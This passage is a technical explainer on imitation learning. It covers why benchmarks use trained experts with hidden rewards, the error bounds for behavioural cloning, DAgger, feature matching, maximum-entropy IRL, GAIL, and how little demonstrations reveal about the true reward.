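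Neither explanation obviously accounts for some of the larger margins. In the same comparison, the DiffAIL algorithm scored 134 on the Walker2D task, where the expert data scored 107, a ratio of about 1.25. Gavenski and colleagues take such results as signs that the demonstrations may not have been ideal and that the learner may not have learned the expert's exact behaviour. A perfect copy would have a ratio of 1, so a ratio well above 1 is evidence of imperfect imitation, even though the learner earns more reward.

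The score cannot show that the learner inferred the reward and optimized for it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, argue that without a true reward or some other correcting signal, an imitator has no mechanism for improving on the expert. DiffAIL's result suggests that an imitator can still exceed the expert, but it cannot detect when it has. A high score also doesn't show that the learner serves the intended goal better. A simulated cheetah that scores 1.08 may have a gait that nobody would want in a real robot.

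### Why researchers train the demonstrator

The most obvious reasons to use a trained expert are money and time, since producing more episodes takes almost none of either. Younis and colleagues' library holds about 55 million recorded steps, most of them from trained agents, planning algorithms and scripted controllers. The only collection made entirely by people contains four datasets.

Researchers can also set the quality of a trained expert, so they know it exactly. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that learns from several demonstrators without being told which of them are good. They trained one agent on the true reward and saved it twice, once early in training and once at the end. They then mixed state-action pairs from the two versions to build six demonstrators, each with a chosen share of expert behaviour. The method's estimates of those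 shares were off by less than 0.004 on average when the true shares ran from 0.1 to 0.9. When the true shares all lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the error rose to between about 0.03 and 0.13, which is nearly as large as the shares. Researchers could not have calculated either error with six human drivers, because nobody knows what fraction of a driver's actions are expert ones.

Repeatability matters because small changes in a simulator can make scores incomparable. Younis and colleagues give a changed time limit and a different version of the physics software as examples. Their datasets store the random seeds, task settings and required software versions so that anyone with the same policy can regenerate the same episodes, which isn't possible when the expert is a person. Ho and Ermon likewise released their trained experts with their code, along with a script that samples the demonstrations,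 trains the learners and tests them.

In small tasks, researchers can compute the best possible policy. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses random grid worlds and scales scores so that the optimal policy's return under the true reward is 100, which no policy can exceed on average. Researchers cannot compute the optimal policy for a simulated cheetah, so they use the best agent that somebody has trained as the reference.

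A known reward also lets researchers find out what the expert would do in a different world. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses new dynamics, such as a more slippery floor in the corridor example, and then sees an expert that acts optimally under them. A program can produce that expert by solving the task again with the same reward. A human demonstrator would need to practise in each new world and might never act optimally in any of them.

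### Why the learner must not see the reward

Imitation learning is by definition learning without a reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists driving and conversation as typical uses of imitation learning, and an experiment that revealed the reward to the learner would no longer represent such tasks.

Giving the learner the reward would also mean that the experiment no longer measured imitation. A learner that receives the reward can ignore the demonstrations and do ordinary reinforcement learning, as the expert did. It can also combine the two, which Kostrikov and colleagues treat as a separate line of research in which demonstrations guide exploration. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis built such a system. Their agent observes the states an expert passed through, collects its own rewards, and switches between following the expert and relying on its own experience, depending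 on which looks better. It earned up to 130% more than a standard algorithm without an expert. This approach is useful where a reward exists, but the agent's final return doesn't show how much it learned from the demonstrations, because it might have reached the same return by practicing with the reward alone.

Hiding the reward lets researchers use it as a held-out test. In most of machine learning, researchers keep some data out of training to check the result, because a model can do well on its training data by memorising them. In imitation learning, the hidden reward provides a similar check and reveals mistakes that a direct comparison of actions would miss. Suppose a learner goes left in cell 1 and right in cells 2, 3 and 4. It agrees with the expert in three cells out of four, yet it pushes against the wall forever and never reaches the goal. Gavenski and colleagues make the same point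 about measures of distance between trajectories. An agent that follows the expert closely but stops just short of the goal can score better than one that reaches the goal by another route.

The comparison with held-out data is imperfect because the reward used for testing also shaped the demonstrations. A learner that copies the expert exactly will score 1, whatever the reward was. For other learners, evaluators can use the reward to weigh errors by how much they matter to the task. They can't do this in real imitation tasks, where, as *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) notes, the true returns are unknown.

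### What the learner may still use

Without the reward, the learner still has several sources of information, and the rules differ from paper to paper.

- The expert's states are always available. In some experiments they are all the learner gets. The main method in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* receives one trajectory of states and has to discover by practice which actions produce them.
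- The expert's actions are usually available too, and behavioural cloning can't work without them.
- Many learners may practise in the simulator. Ho and Ermon's learner took 25 million steps in HalfCheetah to make use of at most 1,250 expert pairs. They note that this amount of practice was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true costs.
- Some learners get extra recordings that show no skill. The latent Wasserstein method first studies 10,000 pairs of successive states from an agent that moves at random, which teaches it something about how the simulated body behaves.
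- A few may question the expert. Ho and Ermon forbid this. Pan and colleagues ask an expert to check five of the learner's guesses about which actions are good, because their method can otherwise get good and bad the wrong way round, and they found that a single question worked about as well.

A learner that practises also finds out when an episode ends, unless the researchers hide it. In many tasks the episode ends because the agent has reached the goal or fallen over, so the ending can reveal information about the hidden reward.

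### The protocol in 2025 and 2026

The protocol is still standard for comparing imitation algorithms on simulated control tasks. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) follows it almost step for step. The researchers took eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, trained an agent on each with DrQ-v2, a recent reinforcement learning algorithm, used the resulting policy as the expert, recorded it, and compared the learners by their return. Pan and colleagues did much the same with another algorithm, SAC. Others skip the training and download an expert's recordings from D4RL.

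The coded function sometimes replaces people in other roles too. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) concerns learners that receive feedback as well as demonstrations, for instance to keep a simulated swimmer below a speed limit. Trained agents supply the demonstrations, and a program supplies the feedback by converting a coded cost into criticism, without ever giving praise. In a real application, a human critic would give the feedback.

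Robot manipulation research often keeps the simulator but replaces the return with a success rate. *MinInter* (2026) starts from ten expert demonstrations of each task, such as stacking blocks, and uses a program to vary them, generating 1,000 successful trajectories for every version of the task. A trajectory counts as successful if it passes a coded test. Someone therefore still has to specify what the task requires, but "the block is on top of the other block" is much easier to write than a reward that can train an expert from scratch.

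*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) departs from the protocol at the scoring stage. Its medical simulator gives +1 when a patient is fit for discharge and −1 when at least two vital measurements are abnormal. The researchers use this reward to construct an expert-like policy and generate demonstrations, then stop using it. They transfer what they have learned to a new setting, where they train and evaluate with the reward recovered from the demonstrations. This is closer to the position of a hospital that has records of good doctors but no formula for good treatment. However, the evaluation no longer directly measures whether the simulated patients do better under the simulator's original reward.

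## How a learner imitates without a reward

A learner can score well on a reward it never sees because its score depends only on which state-action pairs it visits and how often. If it matches the expert in both, it collects the same rewards, whatever they are. Imitation methods differ mainly in how they bring the learner's visits close to the expert's using only a few recordings of the expert.

### A guarantee that holds for every reward

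The occupancy measure of a policy counts how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

Each visit earns the reward for that pair, so the expected return is the sum of $\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs. Subtracting the learner's return from the expert's gives

$$G(\text{expert}) - G(\text{learner}) = \sum_{s,a} \big[\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_L(s,a)\big]\, r(s,a) \;\le\; r_{\max} \sum_{s,a} \big|\rho_E(s,a) - \rho_L(s,a)\big|$$

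where $r_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. The right-hand side contains no other information about the reward function.

Suppose a learner copies the corridor expert, except that in cell 1 it walks into the wall one time in ten. It still makes each of the expert's four moves once, but it also bumps into the wall 1/9 times on average, so the two occupancy measures differ by 1/9 in total. The largest reward in the corridor is 9, so the bound on the loss is 9 × 1/9 = 1. The actual loss is only 1/9, because each bump reduces the total reward by 1. But the bound would also hold for any other reward function with values between −9 and 9. If touching the wall gave a reward of −9 and the other rewards stayed the same, the loss would be exactly 1.

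Conversely, a learner that must do nearly as well as the expert under any reward has to closely match how often the expert visits each state-action pair. *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning* (Ciosek, 2021) explains why for rewards between 0 and 1 and average reward per step. Suppose the learner falls short of the expert by at most $\epsilon$ under every such reward. Then, for any set of state-action pairs, the share of time the expert spends in the set exceeds the learner's share by at most $\epsilon$. Otherwise, under a reward of 1 inside the set and 0 outside it, the learner would fall short by more than $\epsilon$.

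The derivation doesn't require $r$ to be the function that the programmer coded. If the intended goal is some bounded function of the states and actions, a learner that matches the expert's visits serves that goal about as well as the expert does, even if nobody can write the function down. The learner may still serve it badly if the expert does. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything that the states and actions leave out, such as noise in the corridor.

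### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning never looks at visits. It picks the policy that makes the recorded actions most probable, which means minimising

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

over the recorded pairs. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 pays about 0.1 for that pair, and one that gives it a probability of 0.01 pays about 4.6. Older analyses use a cruder loss that counts the states in which the learner picks a different action.

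Either loss measures mistakes only in states the expert visited. Once the learner makes a mistake, it may enter a state that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose that an episode lasts $H$ steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the states on the expert's path. The expected number of disagreements along that path is $H\epsilon$, so the chance of leaving it at all is at most $H\epsilon$. A learner that has left it may pay 1 for every remaining step, which is at most $H$ in total. Multiplying the two gives

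$$\text{extra cost} \le H^2 \epsilon$$

With an error of 0.01 and 100 steps, the bound on the extra cost is 100² × 0.01 = 100. This is uninformative, because no policy's total cost over 100 steps can exceed 100. The error would have to fall to 0.0001 for the bound to be 1.

The worst case can happen, for example in a corridor lengthened to 101 cells, where the expert takes 100 steps. Each step spent pushing against the wall carries a penalty of 1, and other steps carry none. A learner that goes left in the first cell and right in all the others disagrees with the expert in one state out of 100. It spends the whole episode at the wall and gets a total penalty of 100, while the expert gets none.

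Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also cite a less extreme example in which a learner predicts a sequence, using its previous output as input. For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 predictions, the formula they give comes to about 29 expected mistakes, compared with 1 if mistakes did not affect later predictions. This could happen when each answer builds on the last, so that a learner stays wrong until a second mistake cancels the first.

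### Asking the expert again

The same paper introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the expert's advice for the states the learner reaches.

1. Record the expert and train a first clone on the recordings.
2. Let the clone act and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset and train a new clone on everything collected so far.
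5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the clone that does best in validation.

In the stretched corridor, one round is enough. The first clone gets stuck in cell 1, the expert answers "right" for that cell, and the next clone trains on the one example the first clone lacked.

The bound improves if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that

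$$\text{extra cost} \le u H \epsilon$$

The proof starts with the learner in control for the whole episode, then gives the expert control of one more step at a time, working backwards from the last step. Each change of control alters the expected cost by at most $u$ times the chance that the two disagree at that step. If every step in the corridor costs 1, a step in the wrong direction adds 2, one for the step and one for the way back, so $u = 2$. If the chance of disagreement is 0.01 at each of 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 2.

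This $\epsilon$ is harder to make small than the one in cloning's bound, because it is the error in states the learner visits. DAgger reduces that error over many rounds, and the number of rounds its guarantee requires grows roughly linearly with the episode's length. In some tasks, even an expert could not recover from certain mistakes, such as driving a car off a cliff. In those tasks $u$ can be as large as $H$, which makes the bound as weak as cloning's.

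Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a human expert and on *Super Mario Bros.* with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. It beat earlier methods on both. A learner can query a program or a trained expert any number of times, though Ho and Ermon do not let their learner query its expert.

### A second look at the quadratic bound

For more than a decade the usual lesson was that cloning suffers badly in long tasks and that interaction cures it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that much of the difference came from the analysis. They count mistakes by episode. If the expert is deterministic and the total return always lies within a range of width $R$, then

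$$G(\text{expert}) - G(\text{learner}) \le R \times P(\text{they disagree at least once in an episode})$$

The learner loses no reward in an episode without a disagreement, and at most $R$ in an episode with one. The probability of a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the learner is in control, because the two behave identically until they first disagree. The change from the expert's states to the learner's, which caused the problem in the older argument, therefore adds no further loss.

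The remaining question is how small cloning can make this probability. Foster and colleagues show that minimising the logarithmic loss above amounts to finding the policy most likely to have produced the recorded episodes as wholes. With $N$ candidate policies, one of which is the expert's, and $m$ demonstrations, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{8R \,\log(2N/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$. The length of the episode doesn't appear. Let the return be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and take a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$. The shortfall is then at most 0.14, whether the task lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ equals $H$ and the bound grows in proportion to the length, but no longer with its square.

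Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct. It starts from a given error per step, while the newer bound starts from a given number of demonstrations. Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better in general, even if it can query the expert as DAgger does. For every number of demonstrations, there is a two-state task in which the best possible shortfall is on the order of $H/m$.

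These results depend on the learner using the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural-network policies do. If it learns a separate rule for each step, $\log N$ grows with $H$, the quadratic growth returns, and questioning the expert can help again. The candidate policies must also include the expert's own, and nobody can check this when the expert is a human driver. If the expert acts partly at random, as many trained experts do, the guarantee weakens from $1/m$ to $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the worst case. Cutting the bound to a tenth then takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many.

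The researchers tested the prediction with experts trained by reinforcement learning on a hidden reward. They cloned a simulated walker and an agent for the Atari game *Beam Rider*, varied the episode length, and rescaled the rewards to keep the range of the return the same. The walker clone's shortfall did not depend on episode length, and the Atari clone's fell slightly as episodes got longer.

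### When actions are continuous

Counting disagreements works for a game controller with a few buttons. But a robot's action is a list of numbers, such as motor torques, and a learner that outputs 0.301 where the expert output 0.300 counts as disagreeing. The two therefore disagree in practically every episode, and the bound guarantees only that the shortfall is at most $R$. It is more useful to ask whether small differences in action lead to only small differences in outcome.

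*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner with small errors on the expert's data can still make large errors during execution, even in a stable system, where the effect of a push dies away exponentially. The expert's actions in this setting are a smooth, deterministic function of the state. For some such systems, any learner that is also smooth and deterministic makes errors during execution that are larger than its errors on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. As an illustration of exponential growth, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% per step reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

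The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own world steady but would destabilise the other, and the learner cannot tell from the recordings which world it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds, since both are stable by themselves, but it would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth policy that imitates well on the recorded states therefore destabilises one of the worlds. In the researchers' simulation of such a system, zero actions and even random actions produced larger errors than cloning at first, but ended up doing better because their errors did not accumulate.

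The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without practice. It also suggests several ways to avoid the problem, some of which robotics engineers had already adopted for other reasons.

- With action chunking, the learner predicts the next four or eight actions together and carries them out without looking at the state in between. During a chunk it cannot react to its own errors and amplify them, so a stable system has time to damp them.
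- A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random numbers and removing the noise in stages, which makes the randomness of its actions depend on the state in complicated ways. In the simulation it accumulated less error than ordinary cloning, and adding chunks reduced the error further.
- Expert recordings that cover a wide enough spread of states let even plain cloning avoid the problem.

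If the system itself is unstable and the learner has only the recordings, no policy or algorithm removes the exponential growth in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues give engineers a reason to use chunks and diffusion policies even when the expert has one simple way of doing the task. Their theorem is about the worst case, though. The walker that Foster and colleagues cloned also has continuous actions, and its shortfall did not grow with episode length.

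### Matching features

A learner that may practise can detect its own drift, because it can compare its visits with those in the recordings. In a large task it cannot compare them pair by pair, since there are far too many pairs and the recordings contain only a few. Abbeel and Ng compare totals of features instead. Their method assumes that the hidden reward is a weighted sum $w^\top \phi(s)$ of known features with unknown weights. For each policy they define the feature expectations

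$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\Big]$$

which are the discounted totals of each feature over an episode. The return is then simply $w^\top \mu(\pi)$, and for any weights whose squares sum to at most 1,

$$\big| w^\top \mu(\text{expert}) - w^\top \mu(\text{learner}) \big| \;\le\; \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\text{expert}) - \mu(\text{learner}) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert \mu(\text{expert}) - \mu(\text{learner}) \rVert$$

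This is the earlier guarantee again, for a smaller family of rewards and with a much smaller quantity to match.

A driving task might have two features, "in the right-hand lane" and "too close to another car". With $\gamma = 0.9$, neither feature's total can exceed 10. If the expert's totals are (8, 1) and the learner's are (7.7, 1.4), they differ by 0.3 and 0.4. The distance between them is $\sqrt{0.09 + 0.16} = 0.5$, so the learner's loss can't exceed 0.5 under any permitted weights. If the hidden weights are (1, 0), only the lane matters and the loss is 0.3. If they are (0.6, −0.8), closeness is also penalised. The expert then scores 4.8 − 0.8 = 4.0 and the learner 4.62 − 1.12 = 3.5, a loss of 0.5, the maximum.

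The algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and training on it. It starts with an arbitrary policy and looks for the reward weights under which the expert beats that policy by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to a list, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats everything on the list. It stops when the widest margin is small enough. The designer can choose a policy from the list, or the learner can pick one at random at the start of each episode, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to the expert's.

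The number of demonstrations the theory requires depends on the number of features, not the number of states, but it is still a conservative estimate. For the driving example, with a tolerated loss of 0.5 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 7,000 trajectories.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 16,384 cells with 64 features, one for each block of 16 by 16 cells. They generated the hidden reward by giving random weights to those blocks, which ensured that the reward was a weighted sum of the features, as the method assumes. Nobody can ensure this outside an experiment, and if the reward is only approximately a weighted sum, the method's guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest gap between the reward and that sum.

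### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Many different policies can have the same feature totals, and many sets of weights can explain the same behaviour. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with the first problem by choosing, from all the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's totals, the one with the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match. When actions have certain outcomes, the result has a simple form:

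$$P(\text{path}) = \frac{e^{\,\text{reward}(\text{path})}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one route has a reward of 2 and the only alternative has a reward of 1, the model expects a driver to take the first about 73% of the time. An expert who sometimes takes the worse route therefore doesn't break the model, as it would break one that assumed perfect choices.

Fitting the weights means making the recorded paths as probable as possible. The direction of improvement is

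$$\text{expert's average feature totals} - \text{model's expected feature totals}$$

If the drivers cover more motorway miles than the model predicts, the weight for motorways goes up. The fitting stops when the predicted totals match the drivers' totals, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee then applies to the learner.

Modelling whole paths avoids a distortion that arises when a model assigns probabilities one action at a time. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two of them start on the same road and split later. Such a model gives the separate route a probability of one half and each of the others a quarter. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

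Ziebart and colleagues applied maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 totals, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns, and used a fifth of the usable trips to fit the weight of each total in the reward. On the other 7,403 trips, the predicted route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The learned model matched at least 90% of the distance on 53% of these trips, and the fastest-route model did so on 43%.

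These drivers had no coded reward, so the researchers could not report a return. Instead, they scored the method by how well it predicted routes outside its training data. That is a reasonable test for a navigation system that should anticipate drivers, but it cannot show whether the predicted routes are good.

The method also needs a map, because it computes its expected totals by working backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards to find the expected traffic on each road segment. It repeats both passes whenever the weights change. This is feasible for a road network with about 300,000 segments and known connections, but not for a simulated humanoid whose state is a list of 376 continuous numbers.

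### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon asked what policy comes out at the end if one infers a reward from an expert and then runs reinforcement learning on it. In their answer, $\psi$ is a penalty that keeps the inferred reward from becoming too elaborate, and $\psi^*$ is a measure of difference that follows from it mathematically:

$$\text{RL}\big(\text{IRL}(\text{expert})\big) = \arg\min_\pi \; \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E) - \text{entropy}(\pi)$$

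The two-stage procedure therefore matches occupancy measures. With no penalty, the match is exact. Inference raises the reward for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does and lowers it for the others. Reinforcement learning then shifts the learner towards the pairs with higher reward, and the adjustment ends when the expert and the learner visit each pair equally often. If $\psi$ permits only rewards that are weighted sums of given features, the formula yields a version of Abbeel and Ng's feature matching.

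An exact match is undesirable with real data. A handful of recordings leaves nearly every pair in a large task unvisited, and a learner that matched them exactly would have to avoid all of those pairs. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a penalty that turns the measurement of difference into a classification problem, which a neural network can solve approximately. Their method is called generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ gives the probability that a pair came from the expert, and the learner and discriminator pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

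$$\min_\pi \max_D \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1 - D(s,a))\big] - \lambda\,\text{entropy}(\pi)$$

(In the original paper, $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner, so $D$ and $1 - D$ are swapped there.) $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method favours varied behaviour, and it was zero in all but one of the tasks.

For a fixed learner, the best discriminator is

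$$D(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

If a pair makes up 1% of the expert's steps and 3% of the learner's, $D$ is 0.25; if the shares are reversed, $D$ is 0.75. The learner receives $-\log(1 - D)$ as its reward, which is about 0.29 for the first pair and 1.39 for the second, so it learns to visit the second more often. When the two occupancy measures are equal, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, so every pair earns the same reward and $D$ is of no use as a description of the task.

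Training proceeds in rounds.

1. The learner acts in the simulator with its current policy, for 50,000 steps per round in most of the larger tasks.
2. The discriminator takes one training step that raises $D$ on the expert's pairs and lowers it on the learner's new ones.
3. The updated discriminator assigns a reward to each of the learner's steps.
4. The learner takes one step of TRPO, the cautious reinforcement learning algorithm that also trained the experts, using those rewards in place of the true reward.

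The policy and the discriminator both start from random values, and the cycle repeats several hundred times.

### The 2016 scores

The normalised scores below come from the average returns Ho and Ermon published. The feature-matching learner is a version of Abbeel and Ng's method for large neural networks.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
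| Walker | 4 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Ant | 4 | 0.39 | −0.46 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 1.07 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 1.08 |

GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, the hardest task, it matched the expert with every dataset, while cloning stayed below 60% even with 240 trajectories. Feature matching did very well on Hopper but worse than random on Ant, as one would expect of a method that depends on suitable features.

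Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, was the exception. With four trajectories, cloning scored 0.82, whereas GAIL scored −0.61 without an entropy bonus and 0.28 with the best setting the researchers tried. With 18 trajectories, cloning still scored slightly higher.

The size of GAIL's advantage elsewhere is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers had thinned the recordings, which hurts cloning in particular. Cloning's scores were also erratic. On Walker it scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories but only 1,264 with 18 and 1,599 with 25, and more data should not make a method that much worse. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven training runs only on the four smallest tasks, so luck in a single run may explain some of these scores. The Humanoid result is harder to dismiss because the gap is wide at all three dataset sizes.

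### The price in practice

GAIL needs fewer demonstrations because it practises at length in a simulator. It took 25 million steps on HalfCheetah and three times as many on Humanoid. A physical robot that acts 20 times per second would need about two weeks without a break to take 25 million steps, and it would fall over repeatedly early in training.

Kostrikov and colleagues cut the amount of practice needed by a factor of about ten by reusing old experience. GAIL discards each batch of steps after one round, but their learner stores every step and keeps training on samples from the store. The discriminator then compares the expert with a mixture of every policy the learner has had, which differs slightly from the comparison the theory calls for. The researchers knew of a mathematical correction but found that the method worked well without it. Ho and Ermon suggested reducing practice by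 starting from a cloned policy, since cloning needs none.

Adversarial training is also unreliable, because the learner's reward changes whenever the discriminator does. In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) warns students that networks trained against each other are "fiddly". Ciosek analyses a much simpler method, which gives a fixed reward of 1 for any state-action pair that appears in the expert's recordings and 0 for any other. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the learner on this reward. Ciosek proves that, with enough recordings, the learner visits state-action pairs with nearly the same frequencies as the expert.

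The proof requires a deterministic expert. Any fixed reward has a deterministic best policy, so this method cannot reproduce an expert who deliberately varies its actions. The proof also assumes a task that goes on indefinitely, so it doesn't address whether the reward encourages the learner to prolong an episode. For 100 states, an expert whose position becomes unpredictable after about ten steps, and a tolerance of 0.1, the theory requires 8 billion recorded steps. Ciosek's experiments on continuous control tasks worked well with real datasets, so the proof is more useful as evidence that the idea is sound than as an estimate of how much data it needs.

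### Cloning and inverse methods in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, inverse reinforcement learning had weaker known guarantees than cloning, even though it can use the environment and cloning cannot. Its error bounds shrank like $1/\sqrt{m}$ for $m$ demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* improves this to $1/m$ for rewards that are weighted sums of features, provided that the method includes an entropy bonus like the one in GAIL's objective. The result holds even if no reward of that form explains the expert perfectly.

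The same paper proves that, with unlimited demonstrations, this kind of inverse reinforcement learning is equivalent to cloning restricted to the policies that a given family of reward functions would produce. Choosing the reward function that best explains the expert leads to the same behaviour as choosing the policy that makes the expert's actions most probable. If the task is deterministic, the equivalence also holds for any finite set of demonstrations. If outcomes are random, the two methods can differ on finite data, and the inverse version has the advantage of being a convex problem, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

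An inferred reward therefore restricts the learner to behaviour that some simple reward would explain, but adds no information about the true reward beyond what the recordings contain. The restriction helps when recordings are few and it is roughly right. Practice adds knowledge of how the environment responds. Roboticists who cannot run millions of practice steps mostly use behavioural cloning, often with action chunks and diffusion policies. Adversarial methods remain common on simulated benchmarks, where practice takes only computing time.

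## What demonstrations reveal about the reward

A reward inferred from the corridor expert's walk only has to make that walk the best one available. Many functions do this, including some that clearly misdescribe the task. This is harmless if the learner stays in the same corridor, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse the reward elsewhere, which is the main reason to infer a reward instead of cloning a policy.

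### Five rewards for the same walk

The table gives the return of the expert's direct walk and of a walk that turns back once under the true reward and four alternative rewards.

| Reward function | Direct walk | Walk that turns back once |
|---|---|---|
| True reward (−1 per step, 10 on arrival) | 6 | 4 |
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| True reward, doubled | 12 | 8 |
| −1 per step, nothing on arrival | −4 | −6 |
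| True reward, shaped | 10 | 8 |

No policy beats the direct walk under any of the five reward functions. Under the zero reward, all policies tie, so that function fits the expert's behavior only because it fits any behavior. Doubling the reward doubles every policy's return, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

The shaped reward adds Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping term to the true reward $R$:

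$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The potential $\Phi$ in the table is the cell number minus 5, so it rises from −4 in cell 1 to 0 in cell 5. Without discounting, it adds 1 to the reward for a step right and subtracts 1 for a step left. The resulting reward is 0 for an ordinary step right, −2 for a step left and 10 for arrival. The potential adds the same total to every completed walk, $\Phi(5) - \Phi(1) = 4$.

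*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also proves that shaping and multiplying the reward by a positive number are the only changes sure to preserve the best policy in every environment.

### A door beside cell 1

Suppose the owner replaces the wall beside cell 1 with a door. Going left from cell 1 now ends the episode, with the usual reward of −1 for the step. Under the true reward, leaving returns −1 and walking to cell 5 returns 6, so the agent should still walk. Under the reward without the arrival bonus, leaving still returns −1 but walking returns −4, so an agent trained on that reward leaves through the door.

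Imitation in the old corridor could not have revealed the difference. Every episode that ended there ended in cell 5, so the bonus added 10 to every finished walk and could not affect the choice between them. Dropping the bonus was a kind of shaping, with a potential of 10 in cells 1 to 4 and 0 in cell 5. In the new corridor, the same shaping would also subtract 10 for going through the door, and the agent would still walk. But the learned function is just "−1 per step", without that penalty, because the old corridor had no door.

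After the change, the agent still walks under the doubled reward, which returns 12 for walking and −2 for leaving. It also still walks under the shaped reward, which returns 10 for walking and 3 for leaving, as long as the potential outside the door is 0. If that potential were 8, leaving would return −1 + 8 + 4 = 11, which is more than 10, so the agent would leave. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires a potential of 0 in every state that ends an episode.

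### What an expert in one environment reveals

Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit a given policy. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the argument for rewards that depend only on the current state. The choice of action then cannot change the immediate reward, only where the agent goes next. The expert's action $a^*$ is best if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to:

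$$\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a^*)\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \quad \text{for every other action } a$$

Here $V(s')$ is the return the expert can expect from state $s'$. Because these are inequalities, they exclude some rewards but never narrow the set to one. The zero reward satisfies all of them. To choose among the remaining rewards, Ng and Russell picked the one under which the expert's policy differs most clearly from the alternatives. This gives a usable answer, but the choice reflects a preference for clear-cut rewards rather than anything the expert did.

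The difficulty is still current. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that an algorithm that enforces only such conditions may return a constant reward, depending on how it breaks ties. They shrink the set by adding more demonstrators, who need not be good at the task. If a researcher knows that a demonstrator falls at most $\epsilon$ short of the best possible return, any reward under which that person falls further short is out. A new demonstrator is certain to exclude something if

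$$\epsilon < \frac{\text{share of time spent on state-action pairs nobody has visited yet}}{\text{number of pairs already visited}}$$

on a scale where the rewards for all pairs sum to 1. With ten pairs already visited and a newcomer who spends 30% of the time on new ones, $\epsilon$ has to be below 0.03. The method depends on somebody knowing these shortfalls.

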